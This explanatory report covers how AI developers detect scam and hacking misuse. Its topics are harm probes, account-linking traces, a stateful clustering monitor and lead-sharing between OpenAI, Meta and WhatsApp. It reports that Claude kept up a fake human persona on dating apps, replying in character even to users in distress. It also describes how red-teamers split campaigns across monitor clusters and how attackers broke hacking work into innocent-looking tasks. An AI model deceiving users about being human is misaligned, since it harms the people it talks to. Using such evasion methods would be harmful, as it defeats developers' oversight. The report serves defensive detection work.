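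In November 2026 Alfano and colleagues reported a probe that located harm better than language-model classifiers did. It reads Reflection AI's own model, Beam, and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on about a million labelled chunks and compared it with text monitors, general-purpose language models given a written policy and asked to score each chunk. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best text monitor at the main setting. The researchers set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent, or at most 1 per cent, of the harmless traces (records of whole sessions, including the model's actions) in a validation set.

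| Share flagged in the test set | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless traces | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5 per cent setting, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but it still did better when the researchers compared the two at a range of equal false positive rates. The gap almost disappeared for whole traces. The probe's advantage at this setting would therefore matter most to a developer that wants to stop a particular reply. A developer choosing which accounts to review would gain little accuracy, although the probe would still be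 much cheaper.

The comparison also favoured the probe because the same labelling system produced both its training labels and the test labels, while the text monitors had only a prompt. A text classifier trained on the same million chunks might have done better. On isolated requests, the text monitors were more accurate than the probe at low false positive rates.

The main test deliberately used difficult harmless traces. Among 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56 per cent at the 5 per cent setting. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the innocent users it was measured on.

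All of these results concern cyber misuse, and Alfano and colleagues write that other harms will need their own training data, policies and evaluations. Probes for scams would probably also need little compute, and they might still be able to follow a long conversation and pick out the few lines that matter, but they might be less accurate. A probe can use only what the model has inferred from the text, so the model's activations will not distinguish a scammer from a husband if nothing in the conversation does.

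### Published accuracy

No AI developer appears to have published the recall, precision or false positive rate of a fraud classifier on its own platform. Anthropic's nearest figure is for its weapons safeguards, which refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure does not measure recall, and fraud is harder to classify because scammers look more like innocent users.

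The best public evidence on scams comes from outside the developers. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 messages from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, from Google Images, and from paid volunteers. Expert annotators labelled 1,295 messages as scams and 645 as clean. They labelled the other 802 (29 per cent) as uncertain because they could not classify them without outside information such as the sender's address.

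Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, labelling 65 per cent of messages correctly after it had received ten examples. The strongest OpenAI model in the test reached 64 per cent with a simple instruction and no examples. It recognised 92 per cent of the scams but only 58 per cent of the clean messages, and annotators had labelled 66 per cent of the messages it called scams as scams. These figures imply that it also called about 620 of the 1,447 other messages scams, although annotators had been unsure about many of those. One small model caught 98.5 per cent of the scams but recognised only 2 per cent of the clean messages, because it called almost everything a scam.

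All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. They also judged messages that people had received, many of which contained a suspicious link or demand, whereas a developer has to judge requests to write or translate such messages. A request may include the scammer's instructions, or it may contain only one harmless-looking sentence from the middle of a romance scam.

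Topcuoglu and colleagues also trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, to recognise scams. It labelled 59 per cent of a 300-message test set correctly, close to the larger models' results. When a security company tried it on 59,991 of its own messages, its accuracy fell to 39 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained for the task, stayed at about 60 per cent. A developer that trains a small classifier on the operations it has already caught risks a similar drop in accuracy when scammers change their stories.

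## Anthropic's 2026 dating-app case: linking accounts when each conversation looks ordinary

In September 2026, Anthropic described an app studio in China that used Claude to build a network of more than 20 fake dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. The conversations contained very little that a classifier could flag. Anthropic labelled the case GTG-15001. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for actors who misuse AI.

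In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 Claude personas on the dating apps. They sent about 2.36 million messages, roughly two per second, and talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic calls the operation a cousin of the 2025 Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. The 2026 operation was much larger but used no new technique.

### Users, paid workers and AI personas

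The apps targeted people in the United States. About three in four profiles in the feed users swiped through were Claude personas. The rest were real people, and users could not tell which were which. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill by buying in-app coins. The studio therefore earned more the longer people kept chatting, and no persona had to ask for money. In OpenAI's terms, the personas supplied the zing, and the coin purchase was the sting.

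The real people were gig workers the studio recruited by invitation. They did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. They also sent messages by tapping one of three replies that an AI model proposed for each matched user. The chosen reply took priority over any automatic reply from Claude. The studio paid the workers for each message, video call and follow-back.

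The personas ran without human help. Their instructions were never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no worker was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio divided the work among models from several developers. Claude held the conversations. A small model from another developer suggested the workers' replies, rated the attractiveness of faces, and moderated photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model produced profile pictures, so no single developer's records covered the whole operation. The image model's developer, for instance, would have seen mainly requests to edit portraits, which are common and usually harmless. The studio also designed the apps to hide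 their payment arrangements and their links to each other from app-store reviewers.

Anthropic's figures measure how many people the apps reached. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that the company did not publish the users' ages or sexes, the amount of money they lost, or the studio's name. It is also not known how many of the 25,000 bought coins. A user who spent a few dollars lost much less than the Date Bait scammers demanded, but had still paid to meet someone who did not exist.

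### What a single conversation could not reveal

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user writes. Anthropic found that the studio's system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Honest companion apps also ask a model to be affectionate and stay in character, but their users know they are talking to a machine. GTG-15001 was fraudulent because the studio advertised the characters as human. Neither the advertising nor the sale of coins was visible in any conversation.

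The most suspicious instruction was that the model must never admit to being automated. But a classifier that flagged this instruction would also flag honest apps whose users want to keep up the illusion of talking to a person. A model could instead answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asked whether it was human, regardless of its instructions. This would have damaged the scheme even if nobody detected it, as long as the model could tell a sincere question from a playful one.

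Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified possible harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still replied in character. These were failures of the model's behaviour as well as of detection, since the conversation itself contained enough to justify a different reply. These exchanges would have been less useful as evidence of fraud, because people in distress also write to honest companion apps.

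Adding up scores over each account would not have helped much here, although it can improve detection when a classifier is weak. If a persona's conversations score no higher than those of a legitimate companion app, the total for a hundred of them will not stand out either. The studio also rotated its traffic among accounts. If 500 accounts had split the traffic equally, each would have sent about 340 messages a day, which is modest for an app.

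The studio's other use of Claude probably provided better evidence than the chats. Anthropic describes the developers' documentation, the coin system and the software that invented likes, none of which was visible in the chats. It does not say how it discovered the operation, but it banned accounts held directly by the studio's employees as well as those that ran the personas. A programmer's request for help with software that fabricates likes reveals more than a persona's messages do, but investigators can use it against the personas' accounts only if they can establish that the same studio controls those accounts and the programmer's.

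### Signs that accounts belong together

Investigators link accounts by looking for shared traces. Payment details are among the strongest, because strangers rarely use the same card, although relatives and colleagues do. Device identifiers can show that one phone or computer has logged in to several accounts. A shared network address is easy to check but is weaker evidence, since many people may use it. Investigators also look for sign-up patterns, such as accounts created minutes apart with email addresses that follow one formula, and for accounts that become busy and fall silent at the same times. Reused instructions can connect accounts that share no technical traces, especially if the wording is long and unusual. Comparing texts by meaning can also find reworded copies.

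Anthropic has used several of these signs against unauthorised distillation, in which another company trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and worked at coordinated times. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks benign, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts indicate an attempt to copy a particular skill.

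Investigators could examine the dating personas in the same way. If thousands of affectionate characters follow the same sequence of stages, they probably come from one company, even though a single such character would be unremarkable. That company might still be honest, so investigators need other evidence to establish fraud.

Developers may know that accounts belong together without knowing who runs them. In a political surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence, based on shared infrastructure, that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for government clients.

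Research on fake reviews supports combining different kinds of evidence. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) addresses accounts that look plausible individually but jointly distort a product's ratings. Its method first tests whether a period's ratings differ from the usual pattern by more than chance would explain, without considering who posted them. It then raises an account's score for each distorted period in which the account took part, and lowers it for periods that match the usual pattern especially closely.

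The researchers added simulated fake reviewers to historical Amazon data and calculated the chance that a fake account would score higher than an ordinary one. When accounts were reused least, the chance was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. It rose to about 80 per cent when fewer accounts posted the same fake reviews. In a test that mixed two kinds of manipulation, the better of two methods reached 75 per cent alone and 87 per cent when combined with evidence that accounts repeatedly acted together.

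Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from their method because an account that appears once leaves no history to score. GTG-15001 used many throwaway accounts. Investigators have to rely on whatever the operators of such a scheme keep using, such as a server or a set of instructions, to follow it.

### A cluster of five accounts

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, and the odds that any two have the same operator are 1 to 100,000. Each trace that two accounts share multiplies those odds, as the clues did in the Date Bait example. A shared payment card or the same unusual instructions multiplies them by 10,000, and a shared network address or sign-up pattern multiplies them by 1,000. The developer links two accounts when the odds reach 100 to 1. No single trace is enough, since even a shared card raises the odds only to 1 to 10.

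| Account | Payment card | Network address | Sign-up pattern | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Address 1 | Pattern 1 | Text 1 |
| B | Card 1 | Address 1 | Pattern 2 | Text 2 |
| C | Card 2 | Address 2 | Pattern 2 | Text 2 |
| D | Card 2 | Address 2 | Pattern 3 | Text 3 |
| E | Card 3 | Address 3 | Pattern 3 | Text 3 |

A and B share a card and an address, so their odds are 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 100 to 1. B and C reach the same odds through their sign-up pattern and instructions, C and D through their card and address, and D and E through their sign-up pattern and instructions. If each account is a point and each link is a line, the result is a simple graph:

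A — B — C — D — E

A cluster is a set of points connected by lines, directly or through other points. A and E therefore belong to the same cluster even though they share no trace. The calculation leaves out traces that differ between accounts, because an operator may vary them on purpose.

The longer a chain of linked accounts is, the more likely it is to contain a wrong link. Odds of 100 to 1 mean that each link has about a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four links are right is 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. For a chain of 50 links, it would be about 60 per cent. Investigators therefore have more reason to trust a dense cluster, in which each account has several links to others, than a long chain.

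### How a shared address joins innocent accounts

In the same example, account F belongs to a teacher at a language school. The teacher sometimes connects through Address 3, as E does, and has copied role-play instructions from a public website. Those instructions happen to be the same as E's. With these two matches, E and F also reach odds of 100 to 1, so F joins the cluster. The school's other 40 accounts share a payment card and an office address with F, so they join too. The cluster now has 46 accounts, 41 of them innocent.

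The developer's mistake was to treat Address 3 as rare. It belongs to a commercial VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through the same few addresses. The weight of a shared address should depend on how many accounts use it:

factor = *s* ÷ (*k* / *N*)

Here *s* is the chance that two accounts with the same operator share the address, *k* is the number of accounts that use it, and *N* is the number of accounts on the platform. If *s* is 0.5, an address with 50 users among the 100,000 accounts multiplies the odds by 1,000, as assumed above. An address with 5,000 users multiplies them by only 10. With this correction, the odds for E and F fall to 1 to 1, and the school's accounts all leave the cluster. E remains because its link to D does not depend on the address. But if thousands of people had copied the instructions, the instructions would also have to be given less weight,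 and E might leave the cluster.

Shared IP addresses are common. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, gives as examples employees on a company VPN and neighbours in an apartment building whose internet provider uses one address for all of them. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that providers do this because older-style internet addresses have run out. Hundreds or thousands of customers may share an address without knowing it, particularly in Africa and parts of Asia.

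The two Cloudflare researchers found that websites limited traffic from these provider-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others. Yet on average, bots made only 7 per cent of requests from the shared addresses, compared with 13.1 per cent from the rest. To reduce mistaken limits, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, partly from the variety of users and destinations in their traffic. It labelled 98 per cent of test addresses correctly. An AI developer could use a similar tool to give shared addresses less weight when linking accounts.

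Correctly linking accounts does not show what each one was used for. Anthropic identified nine accounts linked to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were developing software for an attack-drone swarm. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A developer that assumed all linked accounts were used for the same purpose would misjudge most of these, even if it had good reason to ban all nine.

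### Reseller networks

Accounts are harder to link when the people using them do not control them. GTG-15001 obtained Claude through reseller networks based in China, where Anthropic does not offer the model commercially. Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

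Payment, device and address links may lead only to the reseller, and they can group unrelated customers together. Anthropic examined one account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The operator logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the account, including one who drafted a grant application for virus research.

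Some people whose requests pass through these networks do not know they are using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi models were answering them.

Investigators need traces that belong to the customer rather than the reseller to tell one customer from another. The dating apps' repeated instructions and their servers could both provide such traces. Anthropic found that the operation's requests passed through a proxy in the United States, which it judged to be under the operators' control. A proxy used by one operation is much better evidence that accounts are linked than a commercial VPN with thousands of customers. Anthropic published the proxy's address and several web domains as indicators.

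As part of its work against distillation, Anthropic tries to attribute reseller traffic to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts instead of banning them one by one. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

The vast majority of GTG-15001's accounts were connected to reseller networks, and Anthropic says its broader enforcement against account abuse often disrupts such accounts. A developer can therefore remove part of a scam operation without recognising the scam. But Anthropic gives no figures for how often or how quickly this happens, and the broader enforcement did not prevent the personas from sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

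A developer that bans accounts for resale also has no reason to contact anyone about fake dating apps. Anthropic's investigators had worked out what these accounts were for, so the company could send Apple and Google details of the apps and alert the other AI developers whose models the studio was using.

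## An experiment in detecting misuse spread across many accounts

Shared payment cards and network addresses are of little help when an operator uses throwaway accounts or buys access through a reseller, but the operator may still reuse much the same text. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether a developer could link harmful work spread across many accounts by similarities in meaning, and do so quickly enough to interrupt it. They studied hacking, not fraud.

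The researchers were responding to cases such as a hacking campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. The hackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. An ordinary monitor cannot do this because it scores one conversation at a time. The researchers' monitor is "stateful", meaning that it stores information from earlier conversations, including other users' conversations, and uses it when a new request arrives.

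### How the monitor works

A conventional classifier first gives each request a suspicion score, taking into account the conversation so far. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two apologies for a delayed withdrawal from a trading account would have similar embeddings even if they shared few words.

The monitor then sorts the embeddings into clusters. These are groups of conversations on related subjects, so one cluster may contain many unrelated users, unlike the account clusters that investigators build from technical traces. Each cluster has a centre, a list of numbers that summarises its members. To compare a new request's embedding *e* with the centre *cⱼ* of cluster *j*, the monitor multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a similarity written *e* · *cⱼ*. It then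 applies this rule:

join the cluster with the largest *e* · *cⱼ* if that similarity is at least *τ*; otherwise open a new cluster

Here *τ* is a threshold the developer chooses. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose *τ* is 0.9, one cluster has its centre at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (0, 1). A request with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to the first centre and 0.8 to the second, so the monitor adds it to the first cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre to account for it. A request at (1, 0) would have similarities of 0.8 and 0, both below *τ*, so the monitor would start a new cluster.

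The monitor compares each request with cluster centres because comparing it with every past conversation would take too long. If an embedding has *d* numbers, comparing it with *N* past conversations takes *d* × *N* multiplications, while comparing it with *M* cluster centres takes *d* × *M*. With a million past conversations, 1,000 clusters and 1,000 numbers in each embedding, using clusters reduces the work from a billion multiplications to a million. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch for each request would be even slower, because the work grows with the square of *N*. The advantage of using clusters shrinks if traffic is so varied that the monitor keeps creating new ones. Brown and colleagues also found that the memory the monitor needed grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

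Each cluster has a list of its most suspicious entries, ordered by score and without duplicates. Because the list contains excerpts from users' conversations, a developer could not keep one for customers with zero data retention.

A second check runs if the new request is suspicious by itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has accumulated enough weak evidence. To measure that evidence, the monitor adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster and compares the total with a threshold. The cluster must also contain *k* earlier entries above a minimum score. If *k* is 5 and the threshold is 2, five requests that each score 0.5 will trigger a check, even if none would have done so alone.

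For this check, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious entries together, each with its score and a label for the session it came from. The researchers instructed the model to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and to allow requests that were isolated, defensive or educational. The model then allows or refuses the new request. Very few requests reached this stage, so about 99 per cent took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

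A developer could afford a stronger model for these few requests. Brown and colleagues used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for both checks, so the improvement they measured came from showing the model more evidence. GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025, and either type of monitor would probably do better with a current model.

### The test and its results

The harmful traffic came from AI agents working on exercises from hacking competitions, with each exercise spread over many conversations. The exercises stood in for real attacks, so the monitors had to treat them as forbidden, and ordinary programming and defensive security work as allowed. The researchers do not argue that developers should refuse such exercises.

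The researchers inserted the harmful conversations at random into recorded sessions from coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, for example, they hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 benign ones. The test covered 50 attacks and used five samples of benign traffic.

Recall in this experiment was the share of campaigns caught. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, even if most of its conversations went through. False positives were benign conversations in which the monitor refused something.

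| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, stricter setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at both ratios. At 100 to 1, the ordinary monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many innocent conversations as the stateful one to catch 85 per cent of campaigns.

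The stateful monitor's recall fell to 65.8 per cent at 100 to 1, but dilution by benign traffic does not explain the whole drop. The figures at 1.47 per cent come from a stricter setting, which lowered the ordinary monitor's recall too. That monitor judges each conversation alone, so extra benign traffic should not change its recall at a given false positive rate. The looser setting shows the effect of dilution more clearly. At 10 to 1, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2 per cent of campaigns while refusing at most 3.09 per cent of benign conversations. At 100 to 1, it had to refuse 4.30 per cent to catch 85.0 per cent. Brown and colleagues also report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the ordinary one narrows when the benign background becomes very large.

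Dilution can weaken a stateful monitor by filling its clusters with false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 innocent conversations on some subject gets a high suspicion score. A cluster with 1,000 innocent conversations would contain about one false alarm, which the reviewing model could easily set aside. A cluster with 100,000 would contain about 100, which might push the real evidence off a ten-entry list.

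Dilution also lowers the precision of any monitor. A false positive rate of 1.47 per cent among 27,200 benign conversations means about 400 mistaken refusals. Even if the monitor had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, only about 40 per cent of its flags would have been correct.

The stateful monitor also stopped campaigns earlier. On a measure of the slowest detections, it allowed 25.4 harmful steps with the looser setting at 100 to 1, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the difference comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner.

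Six testers then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker could not. They found that changes in vocabulary could split one campaign between neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. In response, the researchers made the monitor consider several related clusters at once and changed how it selects evidence. They conclude that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide part of a campaign.

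In testing, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers had not designed it to detect them. The testers often reused variations of the same jailbreak under different user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation helped only at first.

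### Would it work on scams?

No one appears to have published a test of this kind of monitoring on scams, so its value against them can only be inferred. Scam centres' use of scripts is somewhat encouraging. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. One worker from a compound in Myanmar described copying and pasting from scripted dialogues. In a division of about 300 people that the researchers studied closely, 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, following detailed playbooks.

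These scripts also reach AI models. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, including to draft replies from pasted chat histories. Some managers had begun circulating collections of prompts that had worked well. If fifty workers paste the same prompt from fifty accounts, their requests should fall into the same cluster.

However, repetition alone would not trigger the second check, because the monitor also requires high suspicion scores. None of the filters tested in the same study detected a romance scam, although one detected nearly all the tax scams. Suppose a cluster's ten highest scores must total 4 to trigger the check, and every romance message in it scores 0.05. The total would be 0.5 whether the cluster contained ten messages or 10,000. The method therefore looks more promising for scams that involve threats or sudden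 fees. For romance scams, the developer would first need a classifier that scores at least some of the messages as suspicious.

Many lawful businesses also work from scripts. Hotel chains, recruitment agencies and customer-service centres send thousands of similar messages, and an honest companion app may give all its characters the same instructions. Repeated text in a cluster is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Potential victims could form clusters too. If a scam operation sends the same text to 100,000 phones, hundreds of recipients might paste it into ChatGPT to ask whether it is genuine. Their requests would look suspicious, be nearly identical and come from many accounts. A reviewing model could often identify these as questions about a possible scam, but some people paste in a message without asking anything.

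To interpret such a cluster, a developer needs to know whether its accounts belong to one operator or to many unrelated people. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier defence that recorded each user's most suspicious requests. It relied on tracing all of a person's activity to a stable identity, such as an account. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might evade it by changing accounts, though opening new ones takes money and effort and may itself look unusual.

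Clustering by meaning partly removes this dependence. It might still have grouped the dating-app studio's throwaway accounts together because their instructions were so similar. But the developer would still need payment and network data to tell whether the accounts belonged to one studio or to several companies using the same template.

Repetition has helped Anthropic expose unauthorised distillation in real traffic. In February 2026, the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. This activity was much easier to detect than most scams because the prompts concentrated on a few valuable abilities and Anthropic also had technical traces linking the accounts. A scam team that translates a few hundred messages a day would leave a pattern that is much harder to detect.

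Misuse is also likely to make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of the traffic in the experiment. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If 10,000 of them worked for scam operations, innocent users would outnumber scammers by about 100,000 to one. If every user had one conversation, a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent would produce nearly 15 million mistaken refusals, compared with at most 10,000 correct ones. Even a rate of 0.05 per cent, which Anthropic reported for refusals of harmless queries under its weapons safeguards, would produce about 500,000 mistaken refusals.

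A developer could reduce this problem by using clusters to guide investigators rather than to refuse requests automatically. The hacking experiment required an answer within moments, but a romance scam can last for weeks, so the developer would have time to group conversations overnight. Anthropic's Clio system already groups conversations by meaning after they take place.

Investigators could also start with text from a confirmed scam and search for similar conversations. If 100 of the 10,000 most similar conversations belonged to the same operation, there would be about 99 innocent conversations for every harmful one, close to the higher ratio in the experiment.

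## The Poipet case and the 2026 industry accord: sharing leads between companies

Investigators need a confirmed scam to start a search for similar conversations, and another company often supplies it. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network, which it made public on 31 July 2026, began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI judged that the network was likely working in or around Poipet, a city near the Thai border that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

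OpenAI does not say what WhatsApp's lead contained, how many accounts it exposed or how long they had been active. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp's help to find the network. Part of the reason is that targets who become suspicious can report a chat to WhatsApp, but usually cannot tell that ChatGPT wrote the messages. Yet some of the network's requests were much less ambiguous than a request for a love letter. Its members used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports and legal notices, and to keep records of fines and debts that workers owed. OpenAI has not explained why this material did not expose the accounts sooner.

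### Signs of forced labour

Some users in the Poipet network created social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. Greig (2026) reported for The Record, a cyber-security news site, that these advertisements targeted people in India. Other users recorded employees' loan repayments and salary deductions, and translated discussions of visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, attempts to escape, and the criminal charges that trafficked people might face for scams they had been forced to run.

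OpenAI concludes that this material fits public reporting on criminal groups that recruit people for seemingly honest jobs, then trap them through debt and coercion, but that the conversations do not reveal any particular person's circumstances. Both conclusions seem right. Lawful employers sometimes lend staff money and deduct it from their pay, so the debt records would prove little alone. Talk of escape is much harder to explain in an ordinary workplace. Together, the debt records and the talk of escape make it likely that the network held some people against their will, but they do not show which accounts those people used.

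The person who kept the debt records could have been a manager, a captive, or someone who had been both. *'I Was Forced to Shock Them'* (2026), a Diplomat feature about Cambodians forced to work in the compounds, quotes a former security guard who regretted torturing nearly 100 Chinese people. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) cites a US Institute of Peace estimate that criminal groups had forced up to 300,000 people worldwide to work as scammers by the end of 2023.

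Banning a captive worker's account leaves the worker captive. Sending a lead to the authorities might free the worker, but the outcome depends on who receives it. *The Accountability Gap* (Pytlak, Weatherby and Scoggin, 2026) found that governments apply laws against trafficking, cybercrime and money laundering unevenly. Police in one country might treat a worker as a trafficking victim, while police in another might prosecute the same person for fraud. The job advertisements offer a more direct way to help. Each must give applicants a way to reply, such as a phone number or account, and a social media company could search for it and remove the advertisement before more people travel. OpenAI does not say whether it shared these contact details.

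### Earlier exchanges with Meta and WhatsApp

AI developers also pass leads to social media companies. In a case OpenAI published in February 2025, scammers used profiles of young women to post comments written with ChatGPT under strangers' social media posts. They mostly targeted men who appeared to be over 40, often doctors or other medical workers, and frequently replied to posts about golf. Within days they suggested moving to a private messaging app. Later they boasted of profits from online investments, which they often credited to a relative who worked in finance.

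OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies. Meta used those findings to begin its own investigation, and told OpenAI that the activity appeared to come from a new compound in Cambodia. OpenAI could see the scammers translating private conversations, while Meta could examine the social media accounts that had posted the comments. Meta also bans criminal organisations that it has formally designated as dangerous. It can therefore remove an account when evidence ties it to a designated compound, even if the account has not yet sent a scam message.

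In the same publication, OpenAI described a task scam it began investigating after a tip from Meta. The scammers translated chats between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised well-paid remote work, and a "mentor" then trained each target to post five-star reviews on websites that imitated luxury brands. The scammers demanded an "activation fee" and urged some targets to borrow it from friends or family.

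OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) drew on evidence from outside the company's systems. The operators sent text messages to apparently random British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. They offered more than $5 for one "like" on TikTok, although some online sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand likes. People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a mentor on Telegram.

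ChatGPT does not appear to have written the first WhatsApp messages in this scam, so OpenAI could not have found them in its own records. Those records did contain translated conversations in several languages that repeatedly named the same supposed employers. Two of them, Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, had already appeared in public reports of alleged task scams. A recurring company name can therefore serve as an indicator, like a phone number or web domain.

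Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (August 2025) described a joint action by WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI against a Cambodian scam centre. The centre's schemes included paid likes and scooter rentals, so this was probably the Wrong Number operation. Meta explained that scammers move people between services so that each company sees only part of the scam.

Meta also announced that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That total covers all of WhatsApp's work against scam centres, and Meta does not say how many bans resulted from information that OpenAI supplied.

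The October 2025 case shows a further benefit of sharing. After WhatsApp banned the operators' groups, they used ChatGPT to write excuses blaming a competitor, so OpenAI could see how they responded to a ban on another service. If they had also drafted invitations to new groups, OpenAI could have passed on the names before the groups filled with targets. OpenAI reported that it and Meta had each shared information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement, but gave no figures. These are all cases in which sharing produced a result, and neither company says how many leads produced none.

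### Following one phone number

None of these publications traces a single indicator from a prompt to a ban on another service, but an invented example can show the steps. A scammer asks ChatGPT to translate a job offer into English. The offer promises £300 a day for rating hotels and gives a WhatsApp number, +44 7700 900123. An OpenAI investigator who is already examining the account notices the number.

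The investigator first has to work out whose number it is. Scammers' prompts may also contain the numbers of victims, or of real companies the scammers are imitating. In this case the offer tells people to write to the number, so it probably belongs to the operation. OpenAI sends WhatsApp the number, the date it appeared and an explanation of its role in the scam, but does not need to send the whole conversation. The date matters because phone companies reassign numbers, and the next holder may be innocent.

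WhatsApp looks up the account registered to the number. The account is nine days old and has written to 600 strangers, 14 of whom have reported it. WhatsApp bans it based on this evidence and OpenAI's lead. It then finds that the same phone has registered 40 other accounts, and sends their numbers to OpenAI.

OpenAI searches its stored prompts for all 41 numbers and finds 12 more ChatGPT accounts. Three of them had drafted or translated the job offer before anyone received it. The other nine pasted in the finished message later, and most asked whether it was genuine. If OpenAI banned every matching account, it would remove nine potential victims along with the three scammers. An exact match is much stronger evidence that an account is connected to a scam than that its user is a scammer.

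Delay can also make a good lead useless. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for only 30 days, so a number that arrived after six weeks might match nothing in them.

OpenAI has described similarly sharing indicators from a hacking case. Users with possible links to North Korea asked ChatGPT to help fix code. The code contained web addresses for malicious programs that security companies did not appear to know about. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now reliably detect the programs. These indicators were easier to verify than a scammer's phone number, because a security company can run a suspicious program and observe what it does.

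### The Global Signal Exchange

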